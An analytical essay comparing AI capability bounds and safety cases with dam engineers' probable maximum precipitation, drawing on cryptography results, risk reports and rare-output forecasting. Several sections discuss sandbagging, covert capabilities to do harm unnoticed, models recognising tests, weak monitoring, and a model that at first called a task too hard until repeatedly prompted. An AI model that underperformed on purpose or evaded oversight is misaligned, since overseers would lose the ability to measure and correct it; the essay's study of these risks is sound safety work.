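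The same model also made an attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened form scrambles the data in 7 rounds instead of 10, and the full cipher remains unaffected. In the first runs, the model's messages described the problem as too hard to be worth attempting, and a researcher had to prompt it several times to keep looking for new ideas. A tester who had stopped after those runs would have wrongly concluded that the model could not improve the attack.

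### The November lattice results

The main US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, held up better. They use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes the standards efficient. On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems much faster than any previously known algorithm, provided the lattices are large enough.

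CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the new attack would take vastly more computation against the actual standards than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards. The new attack gains an advantage only as the degree of the lattice's building blocks grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that standardized schemes use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. The designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA increase security by adding blocks of degree 256, not by making each block larger.

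The US standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards. Anthropic still considers them among the strongest available, but its long-term confidence in structured lattices has fallen, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). This lower confidence seems right, because CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and nobody knows whether the improvements will reach the sizes in use.

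Other systems may have fared worse. On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The government has not said which systems are affected, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026).

A mathematical proof of security still requires such trust, because it usually starts from another assumption. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein criticizes a 2012 paper that offered "very strong hardness guarantees" for one lattice problem. Its proof assumed that the worst cases of a related problem were hard, and Bernstein thinks no expert would now rely on that assumption.

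Confidence in a cipher therefore rests on a record of failed attacks, much as confidence in a PMP estimate rests on a record of storms that didn't exceed it. HAWK's record covered only two years of attacks by humans. AI changed the conditions, as warming does for rainfall, but it can also add to the record. Anthropic reported finding no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattices, and CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for their security. CIRG also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Such reports would let cryptographers avoid the main fault of the American storm catalog, whose compilers mostly looked where a disaster had already happened.

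Even the strongest cipher caps only one task, working out the key by calculation. Claude Mythos Preview has already found exploitable programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and an attacker who uses such an error doesn't have to break the cipher.

### Limits that belong to the task

An engineer can measure a river basin's area long before a storm, because the area doesn't depend on the weather. If the basin covers 100 square kilometers and the PMP is 600 mm, a storm can deliver at most 60 million cubic meters of water to it. Some tasks also have a fixed property that people can measure without predicting how AI will develop.

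Missing information is the best example of such a limit. Suppose a door opens with a random 40-bit code and locks permanently after ten wrong attempts. Any AI, however capable, has a 10/2^40 chance of guessing the code, or about 1 in 110 billion. This limit needs no unproved assumption about computation, but it does assume that the code is truly random and that nobody reveals it. Many secrets are not random. A capable model might work out an unpublished laboratory method from published papers, so withholding the method gives much weaker protection than the code does.

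A project that relies on physical experiments takes at least as long as the number of rounds that must follow one another multiplied by the time each round takes. If cells need two weeks to grow and a project needs ten rounds, it takes at least 20 weeks. An AI can't make the cells grow faster, but it might choose the experiments so well that three rounds are enough, which cuts the minimum to six weeks. The two weeks are a physical quantity, like the basin's area, but the number of rounds depends on a judgment about the AI. The limit is firmest when the time is part of the task itself, as when a study measures how patients are doing a year after treatment.

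Chaos limits forecasts because small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. The real gain is probably smaller. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors at small scales grow faster, so each further refinement in measurement adds less. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks, though the exact figure is uncertain.

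This is a good reason to doubt that any AI could predict three months ahead which day a hurricane will hit Houston. But it gives us little reason to think an AI couldn't carry out a three-month plan, because it can change the plan as events unfold, just as a sailor can cross an ocean without a forecast for the whole voyage.

### A bound low enough to use

True upper bounds on rainfall are easy to find. The atmosphere holds about 13,000 cubic kilometers of water at any moment. If all of it fell on a 100-square-kilometer basin, it would lie 130 kilometers deep. No engineer could build a spillway for that, so the bound is useless, as is Landauer's limit as a cap on AI. A probable maximum precipitation (PMP) of 600 mm is a far less certain upper bound, but an owner can afford a spillway that handles it. A useful bound on an AI has to be higher than what the AI can do, but low enough that people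 can afford to defend against it.

Cryptographers can tolerate unproved bounds because they can add a large safety margin with little extra computation. Moving from AES-128 to AES-256 raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14, about 40 percent more work for the user, and multiplies the number of keys by 2^128. Making a spillway 40 percent larger gives a dam owner nowhere near as much extra margin. HAWK lacked this advantage. Its designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but larger keys would have removed much of its appeal, and they withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

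Whether a task-specific limit on AI is low enough depends on the defense. Suppose a company can detect and stop misuse of its model within four weeks. If the misuser needs at least six weeks of laboratory work, that minimum gives the company time to protect the public. If better planning by the model cuts the minimum to two weeks, a limit still exists, but the misuser can finish before the company stops them.

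## What do today's AI capability bounds rest on?

AI developers bound a model's capabilities by testing it on tasks that resemble a dangerous activity, trying to draw out its best performance, and arguing that it still falls short of what the danger would require. They rarely base these bounds on chips, energy or mathematical proofs. The argument that a model is unable to do something dangerous, called an inability argument, is usually one part of a safety case, a kind of document that engineers developed for older technologies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and says a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from early development to retirement.

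### The steps of an inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a standard structure. A developer who follows it has to:

1. Have a red team, people who play the part of attackers, list the ways in which users or the AI itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained the model.
2. Design proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a model would have to manage before it could carry out the real plan.
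3. Fine-tune the model on the proxy tasks, for example by training it on human demonstrations, and show that it still fails.
4. Argue that the fine-tuning would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
5. Argue that the model will go on failing while people use it, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. Argue that the red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real attackers are.

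Only the model's failure on the proxy tasks is a measurement. The rest is judgment about what the failure means.

One proxy task for biological weapons is to answer more than half of a set of questions on the subject. A model that can't answer basic questions probably can't guide somebody through the whole process of making a weapon. The developer learns very little if the model passes, because plenty of people could pass such a test without being able to make a weapon. Easy tasks give strong evidence of safety only as long as models fail them. Once models pass, the developer needs harder tasks, and it is less clear that an attacker would have to manage each of those.

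*Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but weak for very capable systems, because an AI that could do half of the intellectual work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and then move on to others, such as showing that safeguards would stop a capable model from doing harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument but doesn't claim it would be sound, even for near-future systems.

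### A template for cyberattacks

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) worked out the argument in detail for hacking in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). They describe each threat as a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, someone with technical training but no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

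Goemans and colleagues look for the easiest attack that would still do unacceptable harm, whereas dam engineers look for the worst storm that could reach a site. They reason that a model that can't help with the easiest attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This is reasonable as long as tasks that are harder for people are also harder for models, which isn't always true.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. To decide what score would be worrying, the developer needs to know how people at each skill level perform on the same exercises without the model. The developer therefore needs measurements of people as well as of the AI, much as an engineer needs to know a dam's strength as well as the load on it. The measurements of people may be harder to get right, because volunteers in an experiment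 may be less determined than real attackers.

Testers then try to elicit the model's best performance. For the most sophisticated attackers, they should continue until more effort brings little improvement. Goemans and colleagues list several ways in which this could still go wrong:

- Attackers may know techniques that nobody has published.
- A government may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities to train the model on.
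- Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly on, because their company wants to release it.
- The model may deliberately do worse than it can, which is called sandbagging. In 2024 they thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this.

For the first two problems, they recommend conservative thresholds, so that somewhat better performance in the real world would still not be dangerous. They also suggest having outsiders check the choice of tasks.

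A small test also cannot rule out a low success rate. If a model fails all 38 tasks in a test, its success rate on tasks of that kind could still be almost 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### The size of the margin

Both templates rely on a margin to cover whatever the testers have missed, but they describe its size only in words, as "comfortable" or "sufficiently conservative". *Safety Cases* suggests measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can carry out only a simple practice attack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that attack and a real one. This method can show a gap, but not how quickly a better model or a new technique would close it.

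Developers' early policies gave numbers for how far models could advance between tests. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

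The margin has to be at least as large as the interval, or a model could cross the threshold between one test and the next. DeepMind gave this as its reason for building a safety buffer into its tests. In the earlier illustration, effective compute grew 12-fold a year and task length grew as effective compute to the power of 0.5 to 1. On those assumptions, the intervals work out as follows:

| Developer | Increase in effective compute | Time to reach it | Time if progress is twice as fast | Increase in task length |
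| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 times | 6.7 months | 3.3 months | 2 to 4 times |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 8.7 months | 4.3 months | 2.4 to 6 times |

The faster pace is a realistic case, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

Developers need a margin because of the intervals, but there is no physical or statistical reason to choose a factor of four over three or ten. The same is true of the cap of 1.5 on moisture maximization. The intervals are also small compared with the possible gains from elicitation. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied in 2023 were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, so a single new technique could use up a fourfold margin without anyone training a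 new model.

The thresholds can also change. Since the previous report, Anthropic has changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes. Anyone comparing the margins in two of these reports first has to check that the thresholds are the same.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's recent reports show how much its risk assessments rely on the capability bound in practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own and contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that this conclusion also applied to future models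 within a specified scope.

That was harder to maintain in 2026. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research, and did not think Anthropic's February report adequately supported it.

In June, METR (2026) tried to find a quick upper bound on the abilities of a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that METR had not seen any public model solve. The results gave only a lower bound, as the overflowing jar did for rainfall in the Smethport storm, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to establish an upper bound from testing alone.

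METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks, and choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information on an open-ended research task. The results were consistent with the recent trend in capabilities, and Anthropic supplied a small amount of further evidence for the same conclusion. These are sensible reasons for an estimate, but a weaker basis for a bound than a test that the model clearly fails. METR thought a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

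Anthropic's August report argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning an AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend, was low. Its first claim is a capability bound, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Its other main claims are about how the models tend to behave and whether Anthropic would catch harmful actions in time. Anthropic acknowledges that the covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than it expects.

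Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

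METR's review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. If METR is right, the argument depended mostly on the capability bound. That is a concern because METR had failed to establish an upper bound for Mythos 5 from tests four months earlier.

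In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold need not be dangerous, since it is meant to leave a margin before the danger begins, but the developer may no longer be able to use it as evidence of safety. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

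### Predicting rare outputs from a small test

A test can also miss a harmful response because the response is rare. A developer may try a few thousand requests before releasing a model, while users send billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to predict which rare responses will appear at the larger scale. This is probably the closest method in AI to extrapolating from a flood record to rarer floods.

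For each test request, Jones and colleagues measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives a particular harmful response when the request is sent once. That chance may be one in a million, too low for the response to show up in an ordinary test, but they can calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. Similarly, a hydrologist learns more by recording the highest water level every year than by noting only the years when water ran over the dam.

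Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. To predict these, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, which is the generalized extreme value distribution with a shape parameter of zero. Far out in its tail, the relation between a score and its rarity is a straight line:

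ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) = *a* × ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line it falls by a third again with every tenfold increase in requests:

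| Requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces the response |
| --- | --- |
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which requests happen to be in the test, because each forecast uses only ten points. If the riskiest of the 1,000 requests had a chance of 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 requests would be about 1 in 310, a fifth as high.

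The overall danger can be high even if no single request is very risky. If users send a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the chance of at least one such response is about 63 percent. The same calculation applies to a dam that faces a small risk every year.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts for four models from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, and compared them with what happened in much larger samples. They also tried a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

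| Forecast | Average error, highest ten scores | Average error, bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability for the riskiest request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a given probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (1,000 tested) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Concentrating on the tail clearly helped, as it does with floods, but the average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of their forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average.

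The method was more accurate in some other experiments. In one, the researchers sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time. They were right in 75 percent of cases. In another, they forecast the highest probability that a model with different standing instructions would choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Those forecasts were off by about 5 percentage points on average, though a multiple-choice answer may not show how a model would act in an open-ended situation.

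These forecasts are not upper bounds. Those for the riskiest request were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for forecasts based on a bell curve. It is good for a safety forecast to be too high more often than too low, but nobody would call a flood level a maximum if rivers exceeded it at a third of sites.

The method also assumes that requests in real use resemble those in the test, but attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. Hydrologists don't have this problem, because the moisture in the air doesn't respond to the design of a dam.

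Finally, Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They expect the method to work at much larger scales because the line has to extend only a little further on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 requests to a billion is a millionfold increase, the same as going from a century of rainfall records to 100 million years. At Yucca Mountain, earthquake engineers extended a curve to about that rarity and got ground motions that most seismologists thought impossible. The formula used here keeps every probability below 1, so a forecast can't be impossible in that way, but it can still be far too low. Jones and colleagues assumed a shape parameter of zero for the tail and did not test the alternatives for each forecast, which they recommend for future work.

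AI researchers do have one great advantage over hydrologists. They can send another 100,000 requests and see whether the forecast was right.

### The FrontierMath forecast

Jones and colleagues predict how an existing model will behave. A bound on future models depends on a forecast of progress, which *Safety Cases* suggests developers could make by extrapolating from the computation used in training.

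Recent forecasts of AI progress have often been too low. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would be 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Most of the other panelists predicted even lower scores. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the best score passed his 2026 estimate a year early, reaching 40 percent by the end of 2025, and rose to 94 percent by September 2026.

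Todd gives two reasons for such misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that steady progress tends to multiply low scores rather than add a fixed number of points. A rise from 2 to 4 percent therefore represents as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

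Todd's 32 percent was a central estimate, so its failure doesn't show that an upper bound would have failed. But to cover the actual result of 94 percent, an upper bound would have had to be about three times the estimate, or 96 percent, which rules out almost nothing on a test with a maximum score of 100 percent. The size of the error is clearer in odds. A model that scores 32 percent solves about one problem for every two it fails, and one that scores 94 percent solves about 16 for every one it fails, so the odds differ by a factor of about 33.

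In three of the five formal forecasts that Todd scored, the result fell within the range he had given. His forecasts for FrontierMath and a programming test were both much too low, and two such misses are less likely to be an accident than one.

### Comparison with the rainfall method

Set beside the PMP procedure, an inability argument has a counterpart for most of the steps, but not for the one with the firmest physics:

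| Step in a PMP estimate | Counterpart in an inability argument | How good the match is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storm catalog | Lists of threats, test tasks and results from earlier models | Partial, because developers choose the tasks |
| Transposition | Treating proxy tasks as if they were real attacks, and applying conclusions to later models | Good, and both rest on judgment |
| Moisture maximization | Elicitation raises the score, but nothing supplies a maximum to scale it to | Half of the step is missing |
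| Terrain adjustment | Differences between the test and a real target | No standard correction |
| Envelopment | Taking the best result from several kinds of test | Loose |
| Conversion to a flood | Using human scores to judge what a model's score means for an attacker | Partial |

Elicitation lacks the more important half of moisture maximization, a known upper limit. A meteorologist can look up the most water vapor that air can hold at a given temperature, regardless of how much a particular storm contained. Testers have no such table for what a model can do. They stop when more effort brings little improvement, which shows that they have run out of ideas but not that the model has reached its limit. For example, Claude Mythos Preview improved the attack on weakened AES only after repeated prompting.

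The storm catalog and sets of AI tests also have gaps for different reasons, but both kinds of gap can make an estimate too low. The catalog lacks some storms because surveyors mostly went where a flood had done damage. A set of AI tests may lack the most revealing tasks because the people choosing them would prefer the model to fail. Outsiders can correct some of these problems in either field, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it checked consultants' dew points, but an AI company can often decide what outsiders see and publish.

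In other respects, AI testers are better placed than dam engineers. They can test the actual system whose abilities they want to bound, as often as they like and under conditions they control, whereas dam engineers can't create a storm over a particular valley to measure how much rain falls.

Goemans and colleagues also plan for attacks that nobody has thought of, by responding to them after release instead of bounding them in advance. The developer watches for new attacks, revises the safety case if one appears, and takes the model offline in an emergency. This could fail if the harm comes faster than the response, or if the developer is reluctant to withdraw a profitable product. It also can't work for a model that people have already downloaded, which, like a dam, stays in place even when the original estimate turns out to be too low.

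## What have engineers put in place of a maximum, and could AI do the same?

American engineers are starting to replace the maximum with a very small stated probability. They also use protections that still help when the estimate is wrong. In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the National Academies to review probable maximum precipitation (PMP). The reviewers found flaws in it but in 1994 advised against immediate, widespread changes, partly for "lack of a clearly better alternative". Thirty years later, with weather radar covering most of the country and climate models able to simulate single storms, a new committee thought a better alternative was within reach.

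### From a maximum to a probability

In 2024 the new National Academies committee recommended redefining PMP as the depth that precipitation has an extremely low chance of exceeding in any year, for a given duration, place, area and climate period. The definition doesn't depend on whether rainfall has a limit. Because it includes a climate period, engineers can calculate separate values for today's climate and a warmer one.

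James Smith, the Princeton engineering professor who chaired the committee, still praised the old assumption in part. He called it "the original sin and a brilliant engineering stroke", because it led to very safe designs (Leslie, 2024, *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric*).

The committee did not say how low "extremely low" should be. Rough estimates put the annual exceedance probability (AEP) of current PMP values between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The United States has about 16,000 high-hazard dams, so the choice within that range matters a great deal:

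| AEP for every high-hazard dam | Average failures per year | Average time between failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 7 to 8 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.16 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.016 | 60 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0016 | 600 years |

The committee rounded the first figure to two catastrophic failures a year and thought the public would probably not accept that rate. The table assumes that a dam fails if and only if the rain exceeds its PMP. The first row probably overstates the failure rate of existing dams. At that rate, floods larger than the design flood would have destroyed about 64 dams in the past 40 years, but the committee called such failures exceedingly rare. Either most PMP values are rarer than 1 in 10,000, or dams can withstand more than their design flood.

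The probability for a single dam can be very uncertain. For the 555-square-mile basin above Whittier Narrows Dam in California, analysts put the average AEP of the PMP at about 4.7 × 10^−5, or once in 21,000 years, but the estimate spans nearly three orders of magnitude. The high end of such a range largely determines the average. If 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million are equally likely, the average is 3.7 × 10^−5, almost four times the middle value.

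The committee left federal and state agencies to choose the AEP in national guidance. It suggested that the agencies first work out how rare the conventional PMP values are, because a large change caused only by a new method would create serious problems for dam owners. This is practical, but it could lead agencies to choose whatever probability reproduces the old values. The Weather Bureau did something similar in the 1950s when it changed "maximum possible" to "probable maximum" and kept its numbers. This time, though, regulators would have a probability they could compare between dams and lower to make the standard stricter.

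### Risk-informed decisions

No single probability suits every dam, because some failures would kill far more people than others. Suppose a regulator tolerates an average of one death per 1,000 years from each dam. A dam whose failure would kill 10 people could have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, but one whose failure would kill 1,000 could have only a 1 in 1 million chance. The National Academies plotted four example dams against federal risk guidelines and found that no single annual exceedance probability would satisfy the guidelines for all of them.

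Engineers use the term risk-informed decision making for comparing the chance of a failure with its consequences in this way. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs federal dams in the western United States, traces much of the approach to a framework from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that was not specific to dams. The Canadian utility BC Hydro adopted a risk strategy in 1995, and Australia's committee on large dams did so in 2003. The Bureau of Reclamation issued interim guidelines in April 1997. The Army Corps of Engineers, the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal hydropower regulator, Washington State and California have since adopted the approach.

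An analyst estimates how often floods of each size occur and how likely the dam is to fail in each, then adds up the results. In this invented example, the dam was designed for the 100,000-year flood:

| Size of flood | Chance per year | Chance that the dam fails in it | Contribution to yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000-year to 10,000-year | 9 × 10^−4 | 1% | 0.9 × 10^−5 |
| 10,000-year to 100,000-year | 9 × 10^−5 | 20% | 1.8 × 10^−5 |
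| Larger than the 100,000-year flood | 1 × 10^−5 | 90% | 0.9 × 10^−5 |
| Total | | | 3.6 × 10^−5 |

Three-quarters of the risk comes from floods that the dam should have survived, like the one in which the Edenville dam in Michigan failed. A design standard based only on the largest flood would leave out this risk. If a failure would kill 200 people, the average is 0.0072 deaths a year, seven times the tolerated level. A warning system that got 90 percent of those people out in time would lower the average to 0.00072, below the tolerated level, without any change to the spillway.

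The calculation needs the probabilities of very rare floods. The engineers who rejected a similar proposal in 1973 didn't have them. Since the late 1990s, analysts have pooled data from many rain gauges to estimate rainfall depths with AEPs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million for individual dams. According to the National Academies, some analysts have used the PMP as the upper end of the curve. This gives larger storms a probability of zero, the assumption that the new definition is meant to avoid.

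### Simulating enough storms

The committee wants to estimate these probabilities with climate models that divide the atmosphere into cells at most a few kilometers wide, small enough to represent individual storms. Researchers would run each model many times from slightly different starting conditions, so each run would produce different weather in the same climate. They would no longer need to move storms from place to place, because the simulations would produce storms everywhere.

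Even so, they would have to extrapolate, because a thousand runs of 30 years each would give only 30,000 simulated years. At any one place, about 30 of those would exceed the 1,000-year depth and about three would exceed the 10,000-year depth, but probably none would exceed the million-year depth. The National Academies therefore recommended fitting an extreme value distribution to the simulated storms. They also found that estimating even a very rare depth takes far less data than estimating an upper bound, where one exists, which is a strong practical reason to stop looking for the maximum.

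They also advised fitting the curve only to storms above a high threshold, rather than to the largest storm of each year. Otherwise, ordinary thunderstorms could hide the behavior of a rarer, more dangerous kind of storm. But this requires more simulation. If a storm passes the threshold only once in ten years, researchers need ten times as many simulated years to collect the same number of storms.

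The models may also be wrong. Before engineers rely on them, the committee wants a formal evaluation of whether they reproduce each type of extreme storm for the correct physical reasons. Small basins will be the hardest to model. Half of the country's high-hazard dams have drainage areas under 20 square kilometers, which is smaller than a single cell in a model with a 5-kilometer grid.

### The 2030 deadline

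Congress has required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal weather and climate agency, to make the update. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* directs NOAA to plan for new PMP estimates by June 2030, six years after the National Academies report, and for further updates at least every ten years. NOAA also had until June 2026 to publish national guidance on best practices. The project's leader, Kelly Mahoney, did not mention the guidance in an October update.

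Mahoney (2026) reports in *Project Updates* that NOAA's online library now contains 40 extreme storms from 1996 to 2024, and that the Corps of Engineers is entering older storms into a separate database. Detailed simulations covering several decades are running, and NOAA expects to finish the first sets by early to mid-2027. It has also drafted a plan for a working group on the definition, the statistics and the testing of models.

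Money is a bigger problem. NOAA warned in *Modernizing PMP DRAFT Partnership Engagement Strategy* (2025) that the project would need a new source of funds after September 2026, and a support team left when the fiscal year ended. In *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, NOAA promises the first new estimates by June 2030 only "if fully funded". Smith told Leslie that even those will be interim values, because researchers won't have run enough simulations to rely on models alone. The committee expected the full change to take 10 to 15 years.

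Most engineers therefore still use the old maximum, PMP. *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions* (Holman, Verdin and Keeney, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, notes that many design projects still calculate their floods from it.

### The dispute over earthquakes

For decades, earthquake engineers have had both a deterministic method, based on the maximum credible earthquake, and a probabilistic one, and they still disagree about which to trust. In the earlier example of a dam beside a single fault, the median shaking from the largest earthquake was 0.40 g, and the deterministic design value was 0.73 g.

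If the fault breaks every 5,000 years on average, the 10,000-year shaking is only 0.40 g. A supporter of the deterministic method would object that a dam built for 0.40 g has an even chance of facing stronger shaking when the earthquake happens. People downstream may care more about that risk than about how rarely the earthquake happens. The time between earthquakes is also poorly known, because geologists may have dated only a few past ruptures. And a probabilistic result combines many possible earthquakes, so it does not give engineers a single earthquake to test a design against.

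A supporter of the probabilistic method would reply that designing for 0.73 g gives very unequal protection. Stronger shaking would occur 33 times as often at a dam beside a fault that breaks every 150 years as at one beside the 5,000-year fault. Both dams would have the same "maximum", so their owner might spend money on the wrong one. The deterministic method also involves a choice about probability, since somebody has to pick the percentile of shaking, but it doesn't show how often the result will be exceeded.

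The probabilistic method is better for deciding which of many dams to strengthen first, and the deterministic method is a useful check where earthquakes are rare and would have terrible consequences. Wieland recommends designing for the worse of the two results. This protects against an error that affects only one method, such as a wrong recurrence time, but not against an error they share. For example, both methods would have underestimated the shaking at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant if they had used the same standard ground-motion formula.

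Wieland also argues that more sophisticated analysis doesn't make a dam safer, and that owners should put the money into better design and construction. This is sensible when more analysis would still leave large uncertainty. But analysis can sometimes show where construction is needed, as it would have at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa if the plant's owner had examined its own recordings earlier.

### An exceedance probability for AI

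A developer could try the same change by stating a small probability that a model will exceed some level of ability, instead of arguing that it cannot. To estimate that probability as hydrologists do, the developer would need a large set of comparable events, or a simulator good enough to generate one.

The population is tiny for the capabilities of new models. Suppose developers published 50 capability bounds a year, and after two years nobody had exceeded any of them. The rule used at Yucca Mountain would put the failure rate below about 3 in 100, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 bounds without a failure, or 600 years at that pace. The bounds would not be independent either, because successive models share training methods and testers reuse the same tests.

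Developers have plenty of data on the outputs of an existing model. If a developer checks a billion requests and finds no harmful response of a certain kind, the rate is probably below 3 in a billion. But if users send a billion requests a day, that rate still allows three harmful responses daily. The estimate also holds only while people keep sending similar requests.

Simulators have the same strengths and weaknesses. A tester can run an existing model directly, so there is no need to simulate it. But nobody can reliably simulate the rest of the situation, such as a determined attacker, a badly protected hospital network, or a laboratory with an inexperienced chemist. There is also no trusted simulator for the next model, because scaling laws don't predict abilities.

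Developers could copy the idea of repeated simulation by training the same AI model many times. Training 100 models the size of GPT-4 with different random starting values would take about 2 × 10^27 operations, around a fifteenth of what a gigawatt of H100 chips could perform in a year at full speed. This would show how much abilities vary by chance between models trained in the same way, but not what would happen in a model a hundred times larger, just as a thousand simulations of today's climate are little help in predicting a climate five degrees warmer.

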